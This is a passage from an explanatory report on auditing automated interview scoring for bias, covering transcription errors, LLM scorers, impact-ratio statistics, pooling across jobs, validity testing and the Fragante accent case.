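Loweimi and colleagues reasonably describe the first two models as robust, since a change of one point on a 21-point scale is small. But an employer that ranks applicants also needs their order to stay the same, and with rank correlations of 0.75–0.87, many could change places. Some of that movement comes from randomness in the models, which didn't always give the same transcript the same score.

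Llama was much less reliable. The agreement between its repeated anxiety scores for the same text fell from 0.75 to 0.36 with the least accurate Whisper transcripts, where 1 is perfect agreement. The transcription errors apparently made the model more erratic, and an auditor who scored each transcript only once would miss this. The choice of scoring model mattered more than the choice of Whisper version. The study did not compare demographic groups, so it can't show whether any of these models would disadvantage a particular group.

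It does show why transcript style needs attention. Phi-4 often cited "erm" as evidence of anxiety, and Whisper tends to delete hesitations. A language model that rates an applicant's confidence could treat "erm" the same way, so a reference transcript that restored every "erm" might lower the score.

Using a language model to repair the transcript first is not reliable. *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) reports that GPT-4's corrections did not improve Whisper's transcripts on average. In another system's transcript, GPT-4 misread a garbled mention of the language-learning app Duolingo and made the text worse. Discarding the failed corrections did improve Whisper's transcripts, so some repairs were good. Newer models may do better than GPT-4, but a plausible wrong guess is harder for a recruiter to notice than obvious nonsense.

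Transcription errors can do more harm when the scoring instructions cover language quality. In *Towards Smarter Hiring* (Maity, Deroy and Sarkar, 2025), language models and human resources managers rated Whisper transcripts of students' mock interview answers on six qualities, including fluency and grammar. One transcript reads "Words earlier, like during I was not able to manage my time". A reader can't tell whether the student or Whisper produced "Words earlier", and may mark down the student's grammar either way. Because the managers and the models saw the same transcripts, close agreement between them would not show that the errors were harmless.

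Maity and colleagues also describe two opposite faults in automated scoring. An *oversensitive* scorer changes its score a lot after a small edit, while an *overstable* one hardly reacts to a large edit. An overstable scorer will pass a substitution test because it hardly responds to any change in the text. For example, a score that depends mainly on the length of an answer will hardly change when words are mistranscribed or when the applicant says something different. To check for this, the auditor can replace some answers with irrelevant text of the same length. If the scores hardly change, the lack of a transcription effect is only weak evidence in the system's favor.

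A language model can also score groups differently when the transcripts are accurate. *Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 interview transcripts from UK job seekers with 100 from Indian job seekers and found that the Indian transcripts consistently received lower scores. The quality of the answers may have differed, so this alone doesn't prove bias. But a substitution test would not detect such a bias, because the gap would appear in both the automatic and the reference scores.

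### Human viewers

A recruiter who watches the recording may see the ASR errors in the subtitles. In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman tested the effect of such errors. They used one-minute clips of four talks by Indian entrepreneurs, with AI-generated voices that gave each speaker an American or an Indian accent. Each of 207 US participants watched two clips with the same accent, one with accurate subtitles and one with errors.

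| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Accurate subtitles | Subtitles with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker, American accent | 3.88 | 3.43 |
| Speaker, Indian accent | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Content, American accent | 4.26 | 3.80 |
| Content, Indian accent | 4.21 | 3.87 |

Subtitle errors lowered ratings of the speaker by about half a point and ratings of the content by slightly less. Participants could hear the speaker well but still rated him as less clear and less knowledgeable when the subtitles were wrong. An earlier study by Kim and colleagues found no such effect, but it compared different speakers, whose faces and gestures could also have influenced the ratings. The newer experiment is more convincing on this point because it changed only the voice and the subtitles.

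The researchers found no extra penalty for the Indian accent, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference between accents in speaker ratings ran from −0.24 to 0.24 points, so the study can't rule out an extra penalty about half the size of the main effect. The researchers also generated the American voices from speech with an Indian accent, so those voices may not have sounded fully American.

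An equal penalty for the same errors can still disadvantage a group that gets more of them. In an invented example, bad subtitles lower any speaker's rating by 0.45 points and affect 30% of one group's interviews and 10% of the other's. The first group's average rating then falls by 0.09 points more than the second's.

The size of the effect in hiring is uncertain because the participants were not recruiters and were not hiring anyone. The bad subtitles also came from Google Meet, which made the most errors of the services the researchers tried, with an average WER of 0.31. Subtitles with a third as many errors might do much less harm.

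An employer can run a substitution test to find out whether subtitle errors affect its recruiters' ratings. It would randomly show them past interviews with either automatic or corrected subtitles, with no recruiter seeing both versions of the same interview, and compare the ratings by group.

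## Turning score differences into selection rates

After a substitution test, the auditor applies the employer's cutoff to both sets of scores and counts how many applicants pass in each. Even a small shift in scores can change the result, because it can move applicants near the cutoff from one side to the other.

### From a score gap to an impact ratio

Suppose the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with the same spread. The impact ratio then depends only on *d* and the cutoff. Let *z* be the distance from the higher-scoring group's average up to the cutoff, in standard deviations. The other group's average is *d* lower, so its members have to score *z* + *d* above their own average to pass. The impact ratio is therefore

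impact ratio = [1 − Φ(*z* + *d*)] / [1 − Φ(*z*)],

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x*. Sackett, De Corte and Lievens (2009), in *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off*, tabulate this relationship for employers who are planning a selection process. The table below gives the ratio for three pass rates in the higher-scoring group.

| *d* | 90% pass | 50% pass | 10% pass |
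|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| *d* at which the ratio falls to 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

With a stricter cutoff, a smaller score gap is enough to violate the four-fifths rule. If transcription errors raise the score gap *d* from 0.2 to 0.3, the selection-rate ratio barely changes when 90% pass but drops from 0.69 to 0.57 when 10% pass.

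The ratio is a poor measure of how many people lose out, though. In a lower-scoring group of 500, the same increase in *d* makes about 12 more people fail at the lenient cutoff, 19 at the middle one and only 6 at the strict one. More applicants score near the middle, so a shift moves more of them below a cutoff there.

The ratio also does not measure the size of the score gap. Raghavan and Kim (2026) observe in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* that many efforts to make algorithms fair use the rule to measure legal compliance. In their example, an employer selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.74. Under the normal model, those rates imply a *d* of 0.84. If 10% of white applicants passed, a *d* of 0.16 would produce the same ratio.

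Transcription errors can also break the assumption of equal spread. If they compress one group's scores toward its average, *z* + *d* in the formula becomes (*z* + *d*)/*s*, where *s* is that group's standard deviation divided by the other's. With equal averages and an *s* of 0.9, the ratio of selection rates is 1.0 when half the other group passes but 0.77 when a tenth does.

Real scores can also differ greatly from the bell curve near a cutoff. For Booth and colleagues' simulated shortlist of the top 10%, the formula predicts an impact ratio of about 0.5 for both hireability and openness, but the actual ratios were 0.70 and 0.32. The formula is useful for planning a cutoff or explaining a result, but an auditor who has the scores should count how many people in each group pass.

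### The invented example

In the invented example, applicants whose first language is English score higher on average even with reference transcripts, and ASR errors widen the gap. The auditor sets the cutoff each time so that half the English group passes.

| Transcripts scored | *d* | English passes | Other passes | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.20 | 250 of 500 | 210 of 500 | 0.84 |
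| ASR | 0.30 | 250 of 500 | 191 of 500 | 0.76 |

Transcription errors reduce the second group's passes by 19 and push the ratio below 0.8. A gap of 0.20 would remain even with perfect transcripts, and the auditor has to explain it separately.

Resetting the cutoff matters because errors may lower everyone's scores. With a fixed cutoff, fewer people in both groups would pass, making it harder to see how much of the change came from the gap between them. But the auditor should also repeat the count under the employer's own rule. For example, an employer with exactly 460 places would choose about 260 English speakers and 200 others using the ASR scores, a ratio of 0.77. The errors would move ten places from one group to the other.

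The loss of 19 passes is also a net figure. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.95 within each group (another invented figure), about 35 people in the second group would lose a pass because of the ASR transcripts and 16 would gain one. In the English group, about 25 would lose a pass and 25 would gain one, leaving the total at 250. The choice of transcript would change the results of about 100 of the 1,000 applicants, so the auditor should report gains and losses as well as totals.

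### Statistical significance

The four-fifths rule compares two rates without asking whether chance could explain the difference. A significance test does ask this. For pass rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ in groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the usual test statistic is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)],

where *p* is the pass rate of the two groups combined. Statisticians call this a *z* statistic too, but it has nothing to do with the cutoff. If the groups had the same underlying pass rate, it would fall outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time.

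The table gives the result for the invented example and for a much smaller invented pool with the same ratio. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying ratios reasonably compatible with the data.

| Passes | Impact ratio | *z* statistic | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 and 210, of 500 each | 0.84 | 2.5 | 0.73–0.96 |
| 250 and 191, of 500 each | 0.76 | 3.8 | 0.66–0.88 |
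| 25 and 19, of 50 each | 0.76 | 1.2 | 0.48–1.19 |

The first result passes the four-fifths rule, yet chance alone would produce a difference that large only about one time in 90. The third result fails the rule, but chance could easily explain it. That doesn't rule out a real difference, because with 50 people in each group, a true difference of this size would reach significance only about one time in five. The auditor would need roughly 280 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

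Even with 1,000 applicants, an auditor can't tell which side of 0.8 the underlying ratio is on, since the first two intervals both include 0.8. With very large pools, even a small difference can be statistically significant. If 50% of 10,000 people in one group pass and 48.5% of 10,000 in another, the difference is significant even though the ratio is 0.97. An auditor should therefore report the rates, the ratio and the interval together. The 0.8 threshold may also lose its official backing. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC's agenda projected that rescission of the Uniform Guidelines would take effect in January 2027.

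Neither test accounts for who applied. The Guidelines, as the EEOC publishes them, say that a low ratio may not indicate adverse impact if special recruiting brought in an unusual mix of minority or female candidates, and that a small difference may indicate it if the employer's actions discouraged one group from applying.

#### Small samples

The *z* statistic relies on an approximation that works badly when only a few people pass or fail. Fisher's exact test avoids it. In the smaller invented pool, 44 of the 100 applicants passed. The test calculates how often randomly assigning those 44 passes would split them between the groups at least as unevenly as 25 to 19. The result is 31%, compared with 23% from the approximation.

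The four-fifths rule is especially erratic in small pools. Sackett and colleagues describe an employer that chooses 30 people from 240 majority and 60 minority applicants. Choosing six minority applicants gives a ratio of 1.0, five gives 0.8 and four gives 0.62, so one hiring decision can determine whether the employer passes. If the groups' scores have the same distribution, the ratio still falls below 0.8 in 24% of samples. If *d* is 0.2, it does so in 53%, so the rule misses the gap nearly half the time. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, also found in simulations that the rule often indicated adverse impact when the groups did not differ.

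#### Testing the effect of transcription

An auditor who wants to know whether transcription errors changed the second group's pass rate needs another test, because the same 500 people produced both the 210 passes and the 191. Treating these as results from two separate samples gives a *z* statistic of only 1.2. McNemar's test uses just the people whose result changed. With the invented 35 losses and 16 gains, the statistic is

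(35 − 16) / √(35 + 16) ≈ 2.7,

which is significant.

If few results change, the auditor can treat each change as a coin toss and calculate the exact probability. For example, if five people lose a pass and nobody gains one, a split that lopsided, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in 16, which is suggestive but not significant at the 5% level.

### Gaps that add up

Small gaps can add up within a single interview. If an employer gives equal weight to *k* answers, Sackett and colleagues' formula for the gap in the combined score is

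*d* = (*d*₁ + … + *d*ₖ) / √[*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*],

where *r* is the average correlation between the answers' scores. Suppose an interview has five answers, each with a gap of 0.20, and *r* is 0.4. The gap in the combined score is 0.28. Combining answers cancels some of the random variation between them, but a shift that affects every answer remains. At a cutoff that half of the higher-scoring group passes, any one answer would give an impact ratio of 0.84, while the combined score gives 0.78.

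The same formula explains why adding a test with no gap reduces the overall gap less than one might expect. If an interview with a gap of 0.30 counts equally with an uncorrelated test that has no gap, the combined gap is 0.21, not the simple average of 0.15. Sackett and coauthors say that many of their colleagues expect the simple average.

Gaps also build up from stage to stage. Suppose half of one group and 45% of another pass each of three stages. Every stage has a ratio of 0.9, comfortably above the four-fifths line. But of 1,000 applicants in each group, 125 from the first and 91 from the second get through all three, and the overall ratio is

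0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73.

Multiplying the stages' ratios gives the overall ratio only if the auditor calculates each stage's selection rates from the people who reached that stage and always divides the same group's rate by the other's, even if the result exceeds 1. A stage's ratio can exceed 1 when it offsets a disparity from an earlier stage, as the promotions did in *Connecticut v. Teal*.

One upstream component may affect several of these ratios. If an ASR transcript is used to score the interview and then to write a summary for recruiters, the same garbled answer can count against an applicant twice. Correcting the transcripts might raise both ratios from 0.90 to 0.95, which would bring the overall ratio to 0.81 even if the third stage stayed the same.

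The order of the stages also affects the impact ratio. Sackett and colleagues projected the results for white and Black applicants in a two-stage process in which half the candidates pass each stage. One stage used a cognitive test and a biographical questionnaire, and the other used a structured interview and a measure of conscientiousness. The impact ratio was 0.39 with the interview stage first and 0.45 with it second, while expected job performance was almost the same. They warn against drawing a general rule from this, so an employer that moves its interview should recalculate the ratio.

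### How pooling jobs can hide adverse impact

Employers and vendors often combine applicants for different jobs to get a larger sample. This can hide a disparity that exists in every job.

| Job | Group A passes | Group B passes | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 160 of 200 (80%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Office | 60 of 300 (20%) | 26 of 200 (13%) | 0.65 |
| Both, pooled | 220 of 500 (44%) | 206 of 500 (41%) | 0.94 |

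Group B does significantly worse in both jobs, but more of its members applied for the job that was easier to get, which raises its pooled rate.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found disparities that pooling had hidden. They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The vendor pymetrics had screened all of them by scoring how applicants played online games. A score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend", which the researchers treated as rejection because employers with so many applicants were unlikely to look further.

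Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The company had reported similarly reassuring pooled results. But when the researchers tested each position separately, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, meaning a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications.

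Testing hundreds of positions will produce some false alarms, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. They ranked the *m* *p*-values (the probabilities that chance alone would produce differences at least as large) from smallest to largest. They then found the highest rank *k* at which the *p*-value was no more than 0.05 × *k*/*m*, and counted every result up to that rank as significant. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to 5% or less. Without the correction, 17.6% of positions would have shown adverse impact against Black applicants.

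Even among similar jobs, the average ratio can hide adverse impact in individual positions. In management jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, but 15% of positions still showed adverse impact after the correction. These averages should be interpreted carefully. The researchers compared each group with whichever group did best in that position, so even white applicants, who had the highest pooled rate of the four main groups, averaged only 0.96.

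The position-level findings are strong evidence against relying on pooled rates, though they come from one vendor and about 60% of applicants did not report their race. The researchers expect that they undercounted adverse impact, partly because they had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported their race. They also could not tell whether the scores were valid or where in the system the disparities began.

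An auditor can combine small jobs without mixing their pass rates. For each job, the auditor calculates how many Group B applicants would have passed at that job's overall pass rate. In the invented example, that is 204 in the warehouse and about 34 in the office. The actual numbers were 180 and 26, a total shortfall of about 32. The Mantel–Haenszel test, which assesses whether chance could explain such a total, gives a *z* statistic of 4.9 here, compared with 0.9 from the pooled rates.

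### When many employers share a component

If many employers use the same tool, its errors can hurt the same person repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues found signs of this among people who applied to four positions through pymetrics. Of these applicants, 10% got no recommendation, compared with about 3% expected if each position had rejected applicants independently at the average rate of 42%.

Part of the reason may be that pymetrics stored applicants' game results and reused them for 330 days. One poor session could therefore affect every application in that period, even when the employers used different scoring models. A shared upstream component has a similar effect. Applicants normally record new answers for each employer, so ASR errors won't repeat exactly, but someone whose accent the service handles badly will probably get poor transcripts each time.

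Suppose every employer passes half its applicants, but half of all applicants have a 70% chance of passing at each employer and the other half have a 30% chance. About 12% of people who apply to four employers will fail at all four, compared with 6% if everyone had a 50% chance. No employer would notice the difference, because its overall pass rate is 50% either way.

But repeated rejection doesn't prove repeated error, since some applicants may be less suited to all the jobs they seek. The researchers had no independent measure of suitability. They compared their data with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies, in which repeated rejections were about as common as chance would predict. That comparison is weaker than it looks because the fictitious résumés were designed to be equally appealing, so the experiment had no weak candidates whom every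 employer would turn down.

The researchers also simulated what would have happened if a sample of 939 applicants had applied much more widely. Every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of 495 models. But applicants would have needed to apply to 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

When employers share an ASR service, it makes sense to pool their data to measure transcription errors but calculate selection rates separately for each employer. A single employer may never have enough speakers of a less common language to estimate an error rate, while recordings from many employers can provide them. The effect of those errors on selection still depends on each employer's questions, scoring model and cutoff. Guidance for New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates automated hiring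 tools, lets a vendor give an auditor data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues warn that the city's worked example appears to combine all the data, which could hide the same kind of disparity they found at pymetrics.

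## Testing whether scores are equally valid across groups

Pass rates alone can't show whether scores are equally good evidence about both groups. In the invented example, a gap of 0.20 standard deviations remains between the language groups even with reference transcripts. This gap could reflect a real difference in the quality being measured, a scoring model that undervalues some good answers, or both. Validity methods help separate these explanations by comparing the scores with something outside the pipeline, such as the content of the job, expert ratings or later job performance.

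Besides the Uniform Guidelines, whose future is uncertain, US employers can consult two sets of professional standards. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) publishes principles for validating selection procedures, which it says apply to every procedure, including those that use AI (SIOP, 2024). The other set is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, whose current edition dates from 2014. The American Educational Research Association (AERA) has been asking its members to comment on a revision that includes the chapter on workplace testing, so an auditor should check which edition is current.

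### Three kinds of evidence

*Content evidence* shows that a procedure samples what the job requires. For HireVue's interviews, Liff and colleagues had 15 psychologists compare the competencies with standard descriptions of job requirements, and wrote 216 descriptions of good and poor behavior for the rating scales. This supports the questions and the scales. But the scoring model works from a transcript, so an auditor also has to check whether the transcript preserves the job-relevant part of the answer.

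Experts can mark the passages in a sample of reference transcripts that earn credit under the rating scale. Other reviewers, who don't know the speakers' groups, then check whether the ASR transcripts contain the same evidence. For example, an expert judging adaptability would probably mark both actions in "I rerouted the orders and retrained two colleagues". If the ASR transcript reads "I rooted the orders and we trained two colleagues", the first action is lost and the applicant shares the credit for the second. The auditor can then report, for each group, the share of marked passages whose evidence remains in the ASR transcripts.

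*Criterion-related evidence* shows that scores predict an outcome the employer cares about. Liff and colleagues' five samples included 259 call-center agents, whose customers rated their service, and maintenance workers, whose supervisors rated them after three months. The interview scores came from ASR transcripts, so the average correlation of 0.24 between scores and outcomes already reflects any transcription errors. But the correlation could be lower for people with worse transcripts. Such studies also leave out the applicants whom transcription errors hurt most, because people who don't get the job have no performance record.

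*Construct evidence* concerns whether the score measures the quality it is meant to measure. Booth and colleagues distinguish *deficient* measures, which omit something relevant, from *contaminated* ones, which include something irrelevant. Transcription errors can cause both problems, by deleting evidence of adaptability or by inserting words the applicant never said. A direct check is to take applicants with similar reference scores and see whether those with a higher WER get lower ASR scores. If they do, the score partly measures how accurately the software transcribed their speech.

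The auditor can also check whether scores for different competencies are more strongly correlated in one group than in another. In HireVue's system, communication scores had an average correlation of 0.74 with scores for the other competencies, partly because evaluators rated communication in every answer. Poor transcription could also raise these correlations by lowering several scores together. If the correlations are much higher in the group with worse transcripts, the auditor has reason to suspect that transcription errors are affecting the scores.

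### How noise lowers validity

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in a score that isn't random noise. If transcription adds noise to the scores, then

correlation with ASR scores = correlation with reference scores × √reliability.

Suppose scores from reference transcripts correlate at 0.30 with job performance (an invented figure). The correlation falls to 0.285 with a reliability of 0.9 and to 0.251 with a reliability of 0.7.

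An auditor can estimate this loss without performance data by squaring the correlation between the two sets of scores from the substitution test. In the invented example, that correlation is 0.95, which gives a reliability of about 0.9. The calculation assumes that the errors are random. A shift that lowers every score in a group by the same amount doesn't change the correlation within that group.

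Most employers have too few performance records to detect the loss in validity. An auditor would need records for about 5,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between validities of 0.30 and 0.251. The employer may not notice the loss either, because if it hires the top half of applicants, the expected performance of the people hired falls only from 0.24 to 0.20 standard deviations above the applicant average.

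### Agreement with human ratings

Vendors usually train interview scoring models to reproduce human ratings, so the most common evidence of validity is the correlation between the model's scores and those ratings. Across HireVue's 15 competencies, this correlation ranged from 0.55 to 0.74. An auditor should calculate the correlation and the average difference between scores and ratings within each group. A group's correlation can be low because its members' ratings vary less, so the auditor should also report the spread of ratings in each group.

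All of this assumes the human ratings are correct, which they may not be. Suppose raters mark down speakers with a certain accent by 0.2 points, and transcription errors lower the same speakers' computer scores by 0.2 points. The human and computer scores will show the same gap between groups, and both will be wrong. The risk is realistic. *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?* (Kwako, Wan and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which raters were more lenient toward people who shared their first language. It also cites a review that found a strong disconnect between listeners' opinions of second-language speech and more objective measures, such as how well listeners could transcribe it.

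Scoring transcripts instead of audio only partly protects against accent bias. The model can't respond to an accent directly, but speech recognition errors leave traces of it in the transcript. If raters tend to mark down speakers whose "rerouted" is transcribed as "rooted", the model can learn to mark down "rooted".

Booth and colleagues recommend training raters to a common standard, using a diverse panel, monitoring how well raters agree and removing poor ratings. HireVue did much of this. At least one man and one woman rated each answer, and the company corrected raters who were consistently harsh or lenient. But its panel of 30 was 47% White, 40% Asian and 13% Hispanic. These shares add up to 100%, which implies that no rater was Black.

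A useful extra check is to have some raters score reference transcripts without hearing the audio. If the gap between groups shrinks, something in the voices was affecting the ratings. The raters could be prejudiced, though for a quality such as persuasiveness, the voice could also provide relevant information.

### Differential item functioning

*Differential item functioning* (DIF) means that people from different groups get different scores on an item even though they are equally proficient. In an interview, an item would be a question. To measure DIF, the auditor sorts people into bands by proficiency, compares the groups' average item scores within each band, and combines the differences:

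DIF = Σ *p*ⱼ(*F̄*ⱼ − *R̄*ⱼ) / *SD*,

where *p*ⱼ is the share of the focal group (the one under study) in band *j*, *F̄*ⱼ and *R̄*ⱼ are the focal and comparison groups' average scores in that band, and *SD* is the standard deviation of the item's scores. By a convention in educational testing, an absolute value below 0.17 is weak and one of 0.25 or more is strong.

Finding a measure of proficiency that doesn't have the same problem is hard. If the auditor matches applicants on total interview score, and ASR errors lower every answer equally, the matching will hide their effect completely. Kwako and colleagues avoided this in their study of an English test for US schoolchildren by matching students on listening, reading and writing. An employer could match applicants on a typed work sample or on expert ratings of reference transcripts.

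In grades 9–12, the average DIF between Spanish speakers and nine other language groups was 0.196 in the human ratings, which counts as moderate. It was only 0.025 larger when BERT scored the ASR transcripts. Most of the other groups scored higher in speaking than Spanish speakers who were equally proficient on the rest of the test. DIF was also greater for longer answers, so it may be a bigger problem in interviews, where answers are longer still.

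Kwako and colleagues considered transcription an unlikely cause because human and computer scores showed similar differential item functioning (DIF) for every language group, even though the word error rate (WER) for Vietnamese speakers was nearly three times that for Arabic speakers. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, since the human ratings could themselves have been biased.

An earlier study shows how data cleaning can weaken a DIF test. *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Gender and Racial Bias* (Kwako, Wan and colleagues, 2022) found no significant DIF in the automated scores for one short speaking question. But the researchers had first removed 642 of the 10,147 transcripts because they were blank. Some of these came from silent recordings, but in others the child had spoken, sometimes in a whisper, and Google's software had detected nothing. The result for Vietnamese speakers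 was also close to significant, with a *p*-value of 0.0025 against a threshold of 0.0018 after correction for multiple tests.

### Predicting job performance: the Cleary test

The *Cleary test*, named after the psychologist who proposed it in 1968, asks whether the same score predicts the same job performance in both groups. The auditor fits a regression:

performance = *a* + *b*₁(score) + *b*₂(group) + *b*₃(score × group) + error.

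Here, "group" is one for applicants whose first language is not English and zero for the rest. If *b*₃ is zero, *b*₂ is the difference in performance between people from the two groups who have the same score. A positive *b*₂ means people whose first language is not English do better on the job than their scores predict, as one would expect if transcription errors had lowered those scores. A negative *b*₃ means scores predict performance less strongly in that group, as one would expect if its transcripts were noisier.

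The test is sound in principle but has far too little statistical power to detect most transcription errors. In the invented example, transcription lowers the second group's scores by an extra 0.10 standard deviations. If scores correlate at 0.30 with performance, *b*₂ should be about 0.03 standard deviations of performance (0.10 × 0.30). An auditor would need roughly 16,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. The substitution test would need about 160 because it measures the change in scores directly.

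Unreliable scores can also hide the bias, because the regression treats every score difference as partly random. A group that really averages lower on the quality will then perform slightly worse than the regression predicts, even if the scoring is fair. This lowers *b*₂, while transcription bias raises it. If the 0.20 gap in the invented example's reference scores is entirely real, the two effects cancel at a reliability of about 0.67, and the regression shows no bias. Liff and colleagues report that scores from interviews an average of 44 days apart correlated at 0.72, so this degree of unreliability is quite plausible.

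The outcome measure can also be biased. It is usually a supervisor's rating, and supervisors can react to accents just as interview raters can. If both are biased in the same direction, the score will appear to predict performance equally well for everyone under the Cleary test.

### Amazon's spoken work simulation

The most complete published example is Amazon's *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*. The company invited 9,940 recent hires in US professional jobs, such as software engineering, to take a test in which they recorded answers to five workplace scenarios. About a third took part. Most had grown up or spent most of their lives in the United States, but 18% had lived mainly in China and 16% in India.

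A pool of 40 psychologists listened to the answers and rated seven interpersonal and decision-making skills. Amazon's ASR service transcribed the recordings, and the researchers trained BERT models on the transcripts to reproduce the average ratings. They used the 1,709 participants whom at least five psychologists had rated.

The researchers checked the ASR service against reference transcripts for 467 participants, produced by professional transcribers who also labeled each speaker's accent. The average word error rate (WER) was 0.15, with rates of 0.11 for American accents, 0.21 for Chinese accents and 0.18 for Indian accents. The rate for Chinese accents was nearly twice the rate for American accents, so the researchers' description of these differences as small is hard to accept.

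The table compares the two kinds of scores. The correlations cover 290 people whose answers the models had not been trained on, and the *d* values use white employees as the reference group.

| | Human ratings of audio | Computer scores of ASR text |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with overall job performance | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Correlation with related areas of performance | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| *d*, all Asian employees | −0.43 | −0.50 |
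| *d*, Asian employees from non-English-speaking countries | −0.56 | −0.68 |
| *d*, Asian employees from English-speaking countries | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| *d*, Hispanic employees | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| *d*, Black employees | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The computer predicted performance about as well as the psychologists did, which is good evidence for automated scoring overall. Both correlations are low, partly because Amazon had already selected these people with other tests and interviews, which narrows the range of ability. Adjusting for this and for unreliable performance ratings raises the computer's correlation with performance from 0.12 to 0.23. In the one job with enough data (135 people), the computer scores explained 2.8% of the variation in performance beyond what Amazon's existing tests explained. The number of words a participant spoke had almost no correlation with performance.

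The researchers also ran Cleary tests and reported no predictive bias. This result deserves little weight because the tests would probably have missed a small bias. The chance of detecting one was 0.41 for Asian employees and 0.14 or 0.15 for the other minority groups. The tests also compared racial and ethnic groups, not accents.

#### Why the wider gap isn't proof of transcription bias

*d* could have changed from −0.56 to −0.68 because the human ratings are noisier than the computer scores, and noise makes *d* smaller. The change therefore doesn't show that transcription errors widened the gap, even though it occurred in the group likely to have had the worst transcripts. Among all Asian employees, the gap in rating points was slightly smaller in the computer scores (0.18) than in the human ones (0.20), so *d* grew only because the computer scores were less spread out.

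The study puts the reliability of the average human ratings at 0.91–0.94, which would make noise a minor issue. Those figures seem too high, though. They match the standard formula for an average of all 40 raters, but no participant had more than six. With five or six raters, the formula gives about 0.57–0.71. At a reliability of 0.68, removing the noise from the human ratings would change −0.56 to

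−0.56 / √0.68 ≈ −0.68,

which is exactly the computer's figure. The match is partly luck, and the same adjustment would change −0.20 to −0.24 for Asian employees from English-speaking countries, whose gap in fact stayed the same. Still, noise alone could explain most of the difference.

The two columns also differ in other ways. The psychologists heard the speakers' voices, whereas the models had only text. The models also make their own mistakes, and the researchers trained one of the two with a penalty on group differences, which could offset some of the harm from transcription. A comparison of human ratings of audio with computer scores of ASR text mixes all of these effects. To separate them, an auditor needs two more sets of scores for the same answers.

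| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| People rating audio, and people rating reference transcripts | The effect of voice and accent on raters |
| People rating reference transcripts, and the model scoring them | The scoring model |
| The model scoring reference transcripts, and the model scoring ASR transcripts | Transcription |

The last row is the substitution test. Amazon already had reference transcripts from 467 participants, so most of the expensive work was done.

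### When clear speech is part of the job

An employer might respond that unclear speech is a legitimate reason for a lower score. For some jobs it is, and US courts have accepted the argument, most famously the Ninth Circuit in *Fragante v. City and County of Honolulu* (1989). Manuel Fragante, who had emigrated from the Philippines at 60, applied to be a clerk in the city's motor vehicle office. He scored highest of 721 people on the written exam, but dropped to third place for two jobs after an interview because both interviewers found his accent hard to understand.

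Fragante lost. The clerks dealt with 200 to 300 people a day, many of them angry, and the court accepted that the job required speech the public could understand. But it held that an employer may count an accent against an applicant only when it "interferes materially with job performance". It also told trial courts to take "a very searching look" at employers' claims that an accent does so, since an employer could easily use communication skills as cover for discrimination.

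The decision cites other cases whose outcomes depended on the job. A hotel could refuse to promote a chambermaid to the front desk because she couldn't make herself understood in English, but a university could not deny a man a job supervising a dental laboratory because of his Filipino accent, which didn't interfere with the work. More recently, HR Dive, a trade publication, reported a 2020 appeals court ruling against a nurse whose former employer had declined to rehire her for a job that required strong communication skills, partly over communication problems related to her accent. Critics say courts defer too readily to employers in such cases.

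These decisions offer limited support for an ASR-based score. In *Fragante*, two people who knew the job had listened to the applicant. Even their assessment was open to dispute, because two expert witnesses testified that his speech was comprehensible. A transcription error shows only that one program failed to recognize a word. Colleagues and customers get used to an accent, use context and can ask the speaker to repeat a word. They may also easily understand speech that the software gets wrong, or struggle with speech that it transcribes perfectly.

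An employer that needs clear speech should therefore measure it with human listeners. It could play recordings to people who resemble the job's customers or colleagues and ask them questions about what they heard. Clarity should have its own score, so that unclear speech doesn't also lower an applicant's score for adaptability or problem solving. The main exception would be a job that involves dictating to speech recognition software, where the employer should test applicants with the software used on the job.

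*Fragante* is also a poor guide to how a court would treat a disparate impact claim, because it was a disparate treatment case, in which the applicant had to prove intentional discrimination. The court discounted defects in the interview, including a lack of formal standards and an inadequate rating sheet, because they didn't show intent. In a disparate impact case, such defects could count heavily against the employer.

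### Business necessity and more accurate transcription

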